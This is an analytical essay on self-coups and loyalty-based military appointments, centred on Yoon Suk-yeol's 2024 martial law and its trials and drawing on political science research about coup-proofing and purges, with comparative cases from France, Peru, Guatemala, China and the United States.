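The Seoul High Court will rule on Yoon's appeal against his life sentence on 26 January 2027. On 29 October 2026 the prosecution again asked for the death penalty, arguing that life imprisonment was too lenient (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). A week later Yoon spoke in his own defense for an hour and 19 minutes. He said he had wanted to alert the public to a national crisis caused by the opposition's impeachments and budget cuts (홍 and 이, *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고*, 2026). He said he had expected the Assembly to demand an end to martial law and had accepted the demand when it came.

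Yoon also denied attempting a self-coup. In a written statement, he said that nobody had prepared to dissolve the Assembly, suspend the constitution or take over the press (최, 2026, *윤석열, 2심 최후진술서 "친위쿠데타 아냐…내란죄 될 수 없다"*). His argument relies on the crude planning that also struck the trial court, but it is weakened by the court's finding that he sent soldiers to paralyze the legislature.

On 19 November 2026, the Supreme Court held for the first time that the martial law of 3 December was an insurrection, according to 홍 (2026), in *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*. It was ruling on the case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, and sent his 15-year sentence back to the High Court. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the judges counted Han's actions after the declaration, such as pressing ministers to sign the decree, as participation, but did not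 hold him guilty for helping to convene the cabinet beforehand. The ruling leaves Yoon little room to argue that no insurrection took place, but it does not establish when he began to plan one.

### The warnings of August and September 2024

Opposition lawmakers used appointments to publicly predict martial law three months before it happened. After Yoon nominated Kim Yong-hyun in August 2024, they claimed the choice was part of a government plan to declare martial law. They repeated the claim to Kim at his confirmation hearing on 2 September (The Korea Times, 2024).

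Park Sun-won, a Democratic Party lawmaker, said that Yoon had now filled several key military positions with men who had personal ties to him, all from the same high school. Yoon, Kim and Yeo had all attended Chungam High School. Park suggested that the appointees could play a critical role in imposing martial law. His colleague Choo Mi-ae raised the possibility that Kim would use the reshuffle due in October to put loyalists in important commands.

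Kim said he disagreed. He pointed out that a defense minister and a counterintelligence commander had previously come from the same high school. When the questions continued, he told the lawmakers that a confirmation hearing was no place for "false propaganda based on misinformation".

The Korea Times called the claims "speculations" in its opening sentence. That was fair, since the lawmakers had school ties and a list of posts but no document or witness. A president who simply liked working with old friends, as many do, could have made the same appointments. The lawmakers also belonged to the party with the most to gain from embarrassing Yoon. And martial law seemed unlikely, because South Korea had not had it for about forty years and the opposition's majority could vote it down.

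The lawmakers correctly identified martial law as the method and named two of the men who would use it. But some expected Yoon to use it against public protests, when his main target was the Assembly. Choo was watching for the next reshuffle, although Kwak, Lee Jin-woo and Park An-su, whose commands supplied most of the force at the Assembly, had already been in place for almost a year. A reader who heeded the warning and waited for new appointments in October would therefore have missed these three, and the argument about Chungam High School did not cover them either.

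It is also unclear whether Kim was lying. If the trial court is right that the plan was only two days old when Yoon declared martial law in December, Kim's denial may have been true when he made it, and his critics had judged him correctly even though there was no plot yet to detect. If the drone judgments are right, he tried to provoke North Korea within weeks of that denial. If Cho's account is right, Kim was lying, because he had been discussing martial law with Yoon since before the general election.

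Nobody in government acted on the warning, and Kim took office. The warning may still have helped, because Democratic Party lawmakers had talked about martial law before Yoon declared it and perhaps understood sooner what was happening. But a decree banning political activity would have sent most of them to the Assembly anyway.

### Why the troops did not stop the vote

On 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted the four commanders from the October 2023 reshuffle, along with Moon Sang-ho, who led the Defense Intelligence Command. 최 sets out what the judges found that each had done:

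| Officer | Post | Part in the attempt | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Counterintelligence | Planned arrests; ordered the removal or copying of election servers | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defense | Sent troops to the Assembly; passed on an order to drag lawmakers out | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Defense Intelligence | Sent troops to the election commission to detain staff and take servers | 12 years |
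| Park An-su | Army chief of staff | As martial law commander, issued the decree banning politics; asked police to close the Assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-geun | Special Warfare | Sent special forces to the Assembly and took the leading part in trying to block the vote | 9 years |

None of the five refused to take part on the night, whatever doubts the generals had voiced over dinner. The appointments worked in this limited sense, since Yoon's orders went out through every command he needed.

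The commanders obeyed cautiously, however. Lee told his soldiers to go without weapons. Park forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank ammunition, and the court accepted that this prevented greater harm. Yoon had banned live ammunition, which the trial court counted in his favor at sentencing. The soldiers at the Assembly therefore had little besides their hands to use against the large crowd they faced.

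The critical order was to remove the lawmakers before they could vote. The judges found that Yoon told Lee to send soldiers into the chamber to carry members out one by one, and that Lee passed the order down. Kwak told an Assembly committee on 10 December 2024 that he had orders to keep the Assembly from reaching a quorum (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *South Korea's Political Turmoil*).

Yoon denies giving Kwak the order. According to his written statement, phone records show that Kwak told his subordinates at 12:24 a.m. to pull lawmakers out, seven minutes before Yoon called him. Yoon says that Kim Yong-hyun had ordered the removal of personnel and that Kwak later turned this into a presidential order about lawmakers. The dispute may matter for Yoon's guilt, but it matters less for why the attempt failed, because in either version Kwak's officers had the order in time and the lawmakers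 still voted.

At the commanders' trial, Lee argued that his troops had not used direct physical force. The court took this into account but attributed it to field commanders and soldiers carrying out their task passively, and to citizens resisting them. Open refusal is dangerous for a junior officer, because disobeying a lawful order is a crime and he may have only minutes to decide whether an order is lawful. Moving slowly is much safer, since in a crowd of thousands he could truthfully report that he was unable to get through.

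Yoon could hardly have solved this problem by choosing different generals. In the worked example of six commanders, an order succeeds once every commander obeys. In Seoul the commanders obeyed, but the order also needed the cooperation of hundreds of soldiers, most of whom had no connection to Yoon and had learned what was happening at about the same time as everyone else. Some of their superiors were in the same position. 홍 and 이 report that courts have acquitted Kim Chang-hak, who led the Capital Defense Command's military police unit, and Ko Dong-hee, a planning officer at the Defense Intelligence Command, although both were sent out that night. The trial court reasoned in February that a commander in the field was guilty only if he at least implicitly recognized the insurrection and still carried out its central tasks.

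The police also left a gap between two blockades of the Assembly, during which some lawmakers got in. Yoon says he heard that night that the police were letting lawmakers and Assembly staff through, and that he praised them for it. After seeing Park's martial law decree, the police blocked the Assembly again and shut out everyone, including lawmakers. Yoon argues that he would hardly have praised the police for letting lawmakers in and then ordered those lawmakers arrested at the gate. The gap could equally have resulted from poor planning.

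Yoon announced martial law before sending troops to the Assembly, so lawmakers and protesters could set out at the same time as the soldiers. That sequence probably did as much to defeat the attempt as anyone's reluctance. Louis-Napoleon's police, by contrast, had arrested the leading deputies in their beds before Paris learned of the coup. If Yoon told Lee the truth about wanting to move the troops first, the people who talked him out of it did more to save the Assembly than any of the commanders.

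Kwak became one of the main witnesses against Yoon, who had promoted him. He gave investigators a written statement early on and testified consistently at the impeachment trial and in court. The judges considered his role in trying to block the vote more important than any other commander's, but they gave him the shortest sentence of the five.

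## What research on coup-proofing says about promoting for loyalty

Political scientists who study how rulers choose and remove officers have mostly asked how rulers avoid coups. Few have asked how a ruler gets officers to carry out an illegal order. The focus on coups makes sense for dictatorships, where insiders are usually the greatest danger to the ruler. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013) cites a count of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them (68%).

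A divided and suspicious army may suit a ruler who only needs his officers not to act against him in order to survive, but a self-coup needs officers who will act together, at short notice and at some risk to themselves. Findings about which people a ruler can rely on therefore apply fairly well to self-coups, but findings about how he arranges his forces often do not, because rivalries that prevent a coup can also get in the way of a self-coup.

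Loyalty-based promotion means filling posts by personal allegiance to the ruler rather than by seniority or merit. It could help a ruler stay in power and seize more of it. The supposed drawback, which political scientists call the loyalty–competence trade-off, is that rulers who select for loyalty get less able subordinates.

### Trusted groups and rival forces

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in November 1970, still held it when Quinlivan wrote. All three regimes gave the posts most critical to a coup to relatives or to members of a trusted ethnic or religious group. They built a second armed force alongside the regular army and set up several security agencies, which watched the army and one another and reported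 separately to the leadership. They also encouraged regular officers to become expert at their jobs, so they did not give up competence everywhere.

The size of a ruler's own group limits how far he can rely on it. Alawites, the religious minority at the center of Asad's regime, made up about 12% of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of the population. Even if every Alawite man of that age had served, they would have supplied only 13.7 members of the security forces per 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan estimates that keeping order by force in an internal conflict can take as many as 20 per 1,000, as in Northern Ireland, compared with slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 in the United States. A community needs more than 70,000 people to supply 10,000 soldiers, roughly the lower ranks of one army division. Saddam Hussein's tribe, about 0.1% of Iraqis, was far too small for that.

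A ruler can therefore fill the key commands with people he trusts, but he has to draw ordinary soldiers from the wider population. Elected leaders face the same limit, and they often have fewer people they trust. Men from Yoon's high school could head a ministry and an intelligence command, but they could not make up the whole force of soldiers outside the National Assembly.

A parallel force could help a leader carry out a self-coup, because he can use it instead of an army that might refuse. Rival security agencies can tell him which officers are wavering, but any agency that learns of the plan could also leak it, or hold back to see who wins.

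Coup-proofing seems to reduce coups. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, cites several studies with this result, including one of his own. There is less evidence that it makes officers loyal. According to *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article on the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, coups became rarer, but rulers remained at risk of one even after many years in power. Coup-proofing ended the runs of successive coups and gave rulers more time. The officers may have been no more loyal than before, only less able to stage a coup. If so, a ruler who has gone years without a coup still can't assume that his army would follow an illegal order.

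### Why able subordinates may be less loyal

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models the trade-off between a subordinate's loyalty and his ability. According to Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, it was the first formal model of this trade-off in autocracies. A vizier was a sultan's chief minister, and in the model he stands for any close subordinate. An enemy plots against the dictator and tries to win the vizier over. An able vizier is better at telling strong plots from weak ones, so he knows which enemies to take seriously, but he can also judge when he would gain from betrayal.

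Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of plots are strong and the rest are weak, and that if the vizier joins, strong plots succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 10%. Staying loyal is worth 1 to him, a successful betrayal 2, and a failed one 0. A vizier who can't tell the plots apart has to go by the average chance of success, which is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. Betrayal is then worth 0.68 to him on average, less than the 1 he gets for loyalty, so he always stays loyal.

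An able vizier can tell a strong plot, which is worth 1.8 to join, from a weak one, which is worth 0.2. He reports the weak plots and joins the strong ones, so he deserts the dictator when the dictator needs him most. To keep him, the dictator would have to make loyalty worth more than 1.8. A less able vizier is no more devoted, but he stays loyal because he can't tell when it would be safe to switch sides.

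Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, often settle for mediocre subordinates. One of them later called their work a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013). He thought such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often of little use for exact forecasts.

The same reasoning applies to an officer who receives an illegal order. Suppose obeying is worth 2 to him if the self-coup succeeds and 0 if it fails, and refusing is worth 1. He will obey if he puts the chance of success above one half. An officer who knows only that elected leaders have succeeded in more than four of every five attempts will obey every time. An abler officer will look at the actual plan and refuse if it is likely to fail. A leader who promotes the first officer can be more certain of obedience, but he loses the warning that the second officer's refusal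 would have given him. The model leaves out officers who would refuse because the order is illegal, whatever the self-coup's chances.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains the trade-off between loyalty and competence by what happens to subordinates if the ruler falls. In his model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival, and also does another job, such as running economic policy. A subordinate who does that job well can expect the next ruler to want him too, so he has less to lose than a less able subordinate if the current ruler falls, and less reason to be loyal.

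This version may fit elected leaders better than the first. A capable official in a democracy expects to serve under several presidents, and joining a failed self-coup would ruin that prospect. An official whom no other president would have promoted has less to lose. Hermoza, who would not have been promoted in Peru on seniority, may be an example.

Newer work suggests that rulers who govern through agents choose people who are neither too competent nor too incompetent. In January 2026, Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja presented a model in which the subordinate himself may seize power. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent agents bring in more income for the ruler but are also more tempted to attempt a coup, because they would be better at holding power afterward. In the model, competent rulers are more willing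 to hire competent agents.

Gehlbach gives Stalin's deputy Molotov as an example of the middling choice. Kemal Atatürk, himself very able, could rely on the equally talented İsmet İnönü. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defense minister. If the model is right, outsiders can't reliably identify a loyalty-based appointment by looking for an unimpressive career.

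### Officers who need to save their careers

A poor career can also make an officer more willing to do work his colleagues would avoid. Scharpf and Gläßel (2019), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, studied this in Argentina under dictatorship. Officers who perform badly have little chance of promotion in an ordinary hierarchy. Secret police work offers them another route to promotion, while officers with good prospects have no need to take on such unpleasant work.

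Scharpf and Gläßel tested the argument with data on all 4,287 officers who served between 1975 and 1983. According to the University of Mannheim's *New Publication by Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel*, they found that low achievers stalled in their careers, faced discharge, and were more likely to join the secret police. The regime used this pressure to secure their loyalty. Gläßel told DW that such men prove themselves by doing the dirty work nobody else wants.

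Of the research on loyalty in dictatorships discussed here, this work bears most directly on who will carry out orders that others might refuse. It also suggests that a leader who can't tell which officers are loyal could instead choose those whose careers have stalled, since personnel records show who they are. Cutting posts can put more officers in this position, because some of those who remain will fear for their own jobs. Dismissals may then matter more for their effect on those who stay than for who leaves.

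Scharpf and Gläßel doubt that the threat of prison or discharge will deter the least competent officers, who have poor prospects anyway. Such threats might even increase the share of underachievers, presumably because officers with better prospects become more reluctant to join. A law that punishes officers for obeying illegal orders could have the same effect, by discouraging mainly those least likely to obey.

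The Argentine evidence is a limited guide to self-coups. It shows who joined the secret police, but not who would have refused an order to close a legislature. Secret police officers also worked for a regime that was already in power and could protect them while it lasted. An officer who joins a self-coup may be arrested by the next morning if it fails, so even officers with stalled careers should feel they have something to lose.

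Scharpf and Gläßel have since extended the argument in a book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, which the University of Copenhagen (2026) announced in January. Scharpf believes the same career logic applies in democracies and even in companies, though this can't be tested with the Argentine records. He points to the FBI and the immigration agency ICE in the United States, where he thinks staff cuts and new recruitment schemes create the kind of pressure that can lead to abuses of power.

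### When dictators purge

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) argues that rulers purge their officers when they least fear a coup. Insiders can usually see a purge happening, which gives them a reason to strike before they lose the means to do so. A purge is safest when insiders are temporarily weak, because a coup would probably fail and they will prefer to wait until they recover.

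Her model has two periods. Without a purge, a coup would succeed with probability p₁ in the first and p₂ in the second. A purge of size c by the dictator takes time to work, so it lowers only the second probability, to p₂/(1 + c). The elite will tolerate the purge only if p₂/(1 + c) is at least p₁, so c can't exceed p₂/p₁ − 1.

In the second period the dictator avoids a coup by giving the elite a share of the state's resources. The share equals its chance of a successful coup multiplied by π, the value of power to whoever wins it by force. The largest purge the elite will tolerate therefore saves him π(p₂ − p₁), and he carries it out if its cost is no higher than that. With π = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.5, the model gives these results:

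| Chance of a successful coup now (p₁) | Largest purge the elite tolerates (c) | Chance of a successful coup later, after the purge | Dictator's gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | None: the elite attempts a coup at once | – | – |

Sudduth tested the argument with news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted the removal of an officer or security minister as a purge if he was popular enough to be a threat, had criticized the dictator's policies, or was suspected of plotting. She left out dismissals purely for incompetence. By this definition, dictators carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10%. Koga reports that about 37% of the dictators purged their military at least once.

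Sudduth could not directly observe how weak the elite was, so she looked for events that would weaken it. One is a successful coup, which shows that the new ruler has enough armed support to win and so discourages other officers from challenging him for a while. As she predicted, leaders who had taken power in a coup purged most at the beginning of their rule. Gaafar Nimeiry, for example, took power in Sudan in a 1969 coup and then dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them attempted a coup, but too few others joined him, and the regime executed him.

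She also found that purges became more likely as the estimated chance of a successful coup fell. This agrees with the finding in *Replication Data for: Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* that leaders do less coup-proofing as the risk rises. But purges may reduce the risk of a coup, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

*Purging Militaries* introduces a later and larger dataset of 1,007 purges in 116 countries from 1965 to 2005. It covers 566 leaders, including some who never purged their military. On average, a dictatorship had about a 25% chance of at least one purge in any year, though the figure was 18% in Latin America. These rates are higher than Sudduth's partly because the dataset includes dismissals for incompetence or crime. Leaders who had purged once were likely to do so again. Military purges are fairly routine in dictatorships, which limits how much warning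 a single purge can give.

### Elected leaders in the purge data

The main weakness of these data for studying self-coups is that they leave out democracies. But the classification Sudduth uses can label an elected government a dictatorship because of something it did later, such as refusing to leave after losing an election. Koga's list of the dictators with the most purges includes Fujimori, with five, and Boris Yeltsin of Russia, with seven, although both had won elections. An elected president who dismissed several generals and then left office on time would usually be missing from the data. *Purging Militaries* names data on democracies as a next step, given recent politics in Hungary, Turkey and the United States.

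Sudduth's model still implies that a president in a stable democracy gains almost nothing by reducing the risk of a military coup, because the chance of a successful one is close to zero both now and later. If he removes senior officers anyway, he is probably not coup-proofing, though that would usually be the first explanation in a dictatorship. He may disagree with them about policy, want to reward friends or need someone to blame for a failure. He may also expect them to refuse an order. The model doesn't show which of these reasons is the true one.

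Sudduth's argument about timing could apply to such a purge if the danger were resistance by legislators and courts instead of a coup. A president would then remove officers when those institutions were least able to respond, perhaps after a large election victory. She did not test this, and the data needed don't seem to exist.

### Concentrating power after a failed coup

A failed coup weakens the ruler's opponents and also shows him who they are. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that rulers rapidly concentrated power after surviving a coup attempt. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, so this opportunity is not rare.

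Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and at first ruled through a council of twelve officers. By 1974 he had given up his administrative duties, and his power seemed to be declining. After part of the council tried to overthrow him in 1975, he cut it to five members, then abolished it in 1977. The regime stopped recruiting officers by professional standards and chose them for their tribal, and later family, ties. After another coup attempt in 1980, Gaddafi built up armed committees, paramilitary units and a brigade under one of his sons.

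Timoneda and colleagues measured how far power rested with the ruler alone, using an index with eight components. They estimated the effect of a failed coup with synthetic control, a method that compares a country with an artificial one built from similar countries that had no failed coup. The ruler's personal power surged after failed coups, but they found no similar surge after failed assassination attempts or the outbreak of civil war. This supports their explanation that the ruler benefits from learning about disloyalty inside the regime, and that danger alone is not enough to produce the surge.

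The index's eight components include military purges and appointments made only for loyalty. Purges often follow failed coups, so they alone might have raised the score. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* reports that the researchers repeated the analysis with each component, and it concludes that purges did not drive the result.

Timoneda and colleagues also doubt that purges are enough to secure a ruler's power. A large purge can alienate the officers who remain, may miss some of the conspirators, and does not guarantee loyalty. The figures in *Purging Militaries* support this doubt. Only about half of the leaders who purged their military more than seven times ran regimes that other researchers classed as personalist, meaning that one person held most of the power.

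Surviving a coup attempt shows a leader who is disloyal, but most elected leaders never face one, so they have to find out another way who would resist them. They can ask officers directly, as Yoon reportedly did with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or give a smaller improper order and see who objects. Both methods also warn the officers that the leader may be planning something worse.

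### Whether purges make officers obey

*Purging Militaries* also tests whether purges affect obedience, though it concerns violence against civilians and not self-coups. A purge might make a dictator's security forces more willing to carry out repression, because loyalists owe him their positions and know that he could remove them too. It might also have the opposite effect, by breaking up experienced units and angering the officers who remain.

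The test covered 108 authoritarian countries and compared how many civilians government forces deliberately killed with and without a purge in the previous five years. It counted only purges for political reasons and controlled for civil war, population, income and earlier killings. Purges in general had no significant effect on the number of deaths, nor did violent purges or purges of top commanders. Only purges of more than 100 people were followed by significantly fewer deaths, and they did not significantly change whether any such killings took place.

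Most victims of the largest purges were middle- or low-ranking officers, which suggests that repression depends heavily on them. This is evidence against the idea that replacing a few top commanders makes an army more obedient. The failure in Seoul fits this well, because the generals passed on their orders but the troops were slow to act.

But the number of deaths is an indirect measure of obedience. Officers may have refused to kill, or been too disorganized to do it. A ruler who had just purged hundreds of people may also have frightened his opponents so much that he had less reason to use force. Repression can go on for years, while a self-coup may need only a few units for a few hours. Losing experienced officers would probably matter less in a self-coup, and having a loyal commander at the right barracks might matter more.

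### Misjudged loyalty, provoked coups and weaker armies

Rulers can't observe loyalty directly. As Sudduth points out, a dictator can punish anyone who opposes him openly, so officers have good reason to hide what they think. The more a ruler rewards loyalty, the more people will fake it. Kinship, a shared school or a stalled career can help him guess who is loyal, but a relative may have ambitions of his own, and an officer who obeys in return for a promotion may later obey someone else who offers him one.

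Researchers have similar trouble working out why an officer left. Baturo and Olar note that it is not always clear whether a new post is a reward or a punishment, and that researchers sometimes treat purges and reshuffles as the same thing. According to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, scholars also disagree about whether a peaceful dismissal counts as a purge or whether the victim must be imprisoned or killed.

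Data on purges are particularly likely to miss officers removed because they might refuse to support a self-coup. Sudduth's rules cover popular rivals, critics of the ruler's policies and suspected plotters. An officer with no following who had never criticized anyone, but whom the ruler expected to follow the constitution, would fit none of these categories. So even the most careful data may omit the removals most closely connected with preparing a self-coup.

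A purge can also provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau, President João Bernardo Vieira dismissed his chief of staff in 1998 and faced a rebellion. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 while the general was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to follow his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif and the replacement.

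If Sudduth is right, such cases are uncommon because rulers avoid purges that look too dangerous, so the purges that do happen make purging seem safer than it is. A general dismissed in a stable democracy is unlikely to attempt a coup, but he can talk to legislators and journalists.

The drawback this research discusses most is military weakness. Quinlivan argues that Iraq and Syria politicized their armies so heavily that they could not use their full strength. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki divided and politicized Iraq's forces, and many people blamed him for their poor performance against the Islamic State. Political scientist Erica De Bruin argues that his choice was still rational because a coup is so dangerous for the leader himself, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq*.

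Egorov and Sonin extend the argument in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* with a theory in which repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to fear if he ever loses power. He then cares more about loyalty and less about competence, which makes him more likely to make disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop.

These costs may not deter a leader who is planning a self-coup. They fall mostly on the country, often years later, while he needs his most reliable units for a few hours in the capital. Powell writes that coup-proofing becomes most harmful when a leader is reluctant to send such units away from the capital to fight, but keeping them there would leave them where he needs them for a self-coup.

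## How well a purge predicts a self-coup

Three of the four leaders discussed so far later attempted a self-coup. The table measures lead time from the first removal the public could see to the seizure of power. Some cases have two plausible starting points.

| | France 1851 | Germany 1938 | Peru 1992 | South Korea 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost a post | Neumayer, then Changarnier | Blomberg, Fritsch and about 14 other senior officers | An intelligence chief, the army commander and generals in line to succeed him | Defense minister Shin; four commands had changed hands earlier |
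| Lead time | 13 months from Neumayer's removal, almost 11 from Changarnier's | None, as no self-coup followed | 20 months from the first removal, under 4 from the army commander's | Under 4 months from Shin's replacement, 14 from the reshuffle |
| Public at the time | The dismissals and the Assembly's debate on them | The departures, with a false explanation | The decrees on command and the appointments | The appointments and the men's school ties |
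| Who gave warning | Thiers and other deputies | Foreign correspondents, about Nazi control of the army | *Caretas*, about Montesinos but not about a coup | Opposition lawmakers |
| Whether people believed it | Partly: the Assembly censured the ministers but never secured troops | Abroad, yes; German papers could not discuss it | Congress repealed one decree but left the rules on tenure | No: the nominee called it false propaganda |
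| Outcome | Succeeded | Hitler took direct command | Succeeded | Failed within hours |

In all four countries, the public could see who had lost their posts but had to guess why. The most accurate guesses usually came from the ruler's political opponents, who would have had reason to raise the alarm even if he had planned nothing. Thiers wanted a different monarchy, and the Korean lawmakers wanted Yoon out of office, so listeners could reasonably discount their warnings.

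The time between a purge and a self-coup varies too much to predict when the coup might come. It ranges from under four months to about twenty, depending partly on which departure is counted as the start. In France and Peru, the ruler may not have decided on a coup when he removed the officers. If so, someone in France who warned of the danger in January 1851 could have been right even though no plan existed yet.

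The method also differed. Someone watching only for dismissals would have noticed the French case and part of the Peruvian one, where the rules on tenure mattered as much as dismissals. They would have missed most of what happened in Seoul, where Yoon mainly promoted men he knew.

### Guatemala in 1993 and Peru in 2022

Some leaders attempt a self-coup without a reliable army. On 25 May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala dissolved Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, and dismissed the attorney general and the human rights ombudsman. The International Commission of Jurists' *The collapse of Constitutional order in Guatemala* (1993) lists these measures and compares them with those Fujimori took the year before. Serrano also put the heads of Congress and the Supreme Court under house arrest and suspended press freedom and the right to protest.

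According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemala's Suspension of Democratic Rule Follows Precedent Set by Peru's Fujimori*, Serrano acted with the military's backing. He lost that backing in less than a week. The archbishop held an outdoor Mass against the coup in defiance of Serrano's decrees, and journalists handed out banned newspapers in the capital. The Los Angeles Times (1993) also describes court employees blocking the entrance to the Supreme Court when Serrano tried to swear in new judges.

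Serrano had dissolved the Constitutional Court, but it still ruled against him and ordered the defense and interior ministers to help enforce the ruling. According to IACL-AIDC Blog's *Symposium*, support from the army, business and the public made enforcement possible. On 31 May the defense minister announced that Serrano had stepped down. According to Christianity Today, the army first backed the vice president as his successor, then pressed Congress to elect the ombudsman whom Serrano had dismissed. Congress did so on 5 June.

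Reports from the time mention no purge of officers before Serrano's attempted self-coup in Guatemala, though their writers were not looking for one. Commanders who owed their careers to him might have stood by him longer, but they would still have faced the same protests and condemnation from the United States, Guatemala's largest trading partner.

In Peru, President Pedro Castillo's attempt collapsed much faster, within a few hours. On 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was due to try for the third time to impeach him, he announced that he was dissolving it and would rule by decree. The armed forces' joint command rejected the move about two hours later, according to The Rio Times, and Congress removed him by 101 votes to six. Several ministers resigned, including the prime minister and the finance minister, according to AS/COA's *Primer*. The Council on Foreign Relations says Castillo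 tried to seek asylum at the Mexican embassy before his arrest.

General Walter Córdova, the army's commander, resigned unexpectedly hours before Castillo's speech. This was a purge with a lead time of less than a day if Castillo pushed him out, but a refusal if he left because he would not take part. LatinNews writes that his departure caused some uncertainty but that the rest of the high command quickly made its position clear. In its account, the attempt was doomed from the start because Castillo, unlike Fujimori in 1992, was not sure of military support.

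Watching the officer corps for a purge would probably have given no useful warning of either attempt. Castillo faced an impeachment vote on the day of his attempt and had no time to replace commanders one by one. Purges may therefore predict self-coups that leaders plan well in advance better than those they improvise under threat. Purges may also predict whether a self-coup succeeds better than whether one is attempted, but two failures are far too few to establish that, and Yoon failed with commanders he had chosen himself.

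Leaders have a strong reason to prepare for a self-coup. Chin and Wright report in Asia Times that only one leader in their data, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, stayed in office for more than a year after a failed attempt. He had to agree to hold an early election in 1996 and not run in it.

### China's generals

A purge is a false alarm if no self-coup follows. China has recently had one of the largest purges on record, with no obvious self-coup in prospect. On 21 September 2026 the Communist Party expelled Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Zhang had been second only to Xi Jinping on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu had run its Joint Staff Department.

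The official announcement, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), attributes the expulsions to serious violations of discipline and law. The official documents quoted in The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) also accuse the two men of forming factions, being disloyal to the party and enriching themselves on an exceptionally large scale. The party has not published the evidence.

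The two expulsions are a small part of a larger purge. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom the leadership had officially removed since 2022. They listed another 65 as possibly purged, mostly on the evidence that the officers had missed meetings they should have attended. Together the 101 had held about 52% of the military's senior posts. Xi himself had promoted 35 officers to the top rank since 2020, and by February 2026, 29 of them had been purged or had probably been purged.

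Some critics think Xi is purging officers to secure his own power. The political scientist Guoguang Wu argues that Xi follows a "Stalin logic" of constant upheaval, in which even his own appointees become suspects. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow (2026) tested this and three other explanations against the careers of 43 officers removed between 2023 and 2025. He found only partial support for a factional explanation. Eighteen of the 43 had served with or near He Weidong, another purged vice chairman, but most had no career link to him or to Miao Hua, the other supposed leader of his faction.

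Wuthnow thinks a campaign to make the forces ready for war explains Xi's military purge better. Before Xi's June 2024 speech on corruption, 13 of the 15 officers removed came from the missile force or the equipment department. Afterward, 21 of 25 came from elsewhere, and most of those 21 were operational commanders. Wuthnow makes an exception for Zhang Youxia, whose removal he finds easier to explain as Xi protecting his own power. Lin and colleagues give politics more weight across the whole purge, arguing that corruption charges cannot explain its full extent.

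The purge may have strengthened Xi, whatever he intended. Diplomats and analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) think it probably has. Tian Shichen, a former defense ministry official, denies that Xi has concentrated personal power and says that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more effective. The party's Central Committee confirmed the removals at the end of October. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that Zhang Shengmin was the only general left on the commission with Xi.

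Xi has no independent legislature or court to close, and most observers expect the party to give him a fourth term in 2027, so he would gain little from a self-coup in the usual sense. The Chinese purge therefore resembles Germany's in 1938 more than Peru's in 1992, and it is weak evidence about whether a purge under an elected president predicts a self-coup.

### American dismissals since 2025

The United States has elections, courts and a legislature that a president could attack, so a purge there could in principle be preparation for a self-coup. In February 2025, a month after returning to office, President Trump replaced the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Q. Brown, and the head of the navy lost her post the same day. By November, The New York Times had counted at least two dozen generals and admirals whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired or sidelined,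 and it called the removals unprecedented in recent decades (*Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation*, 2025).

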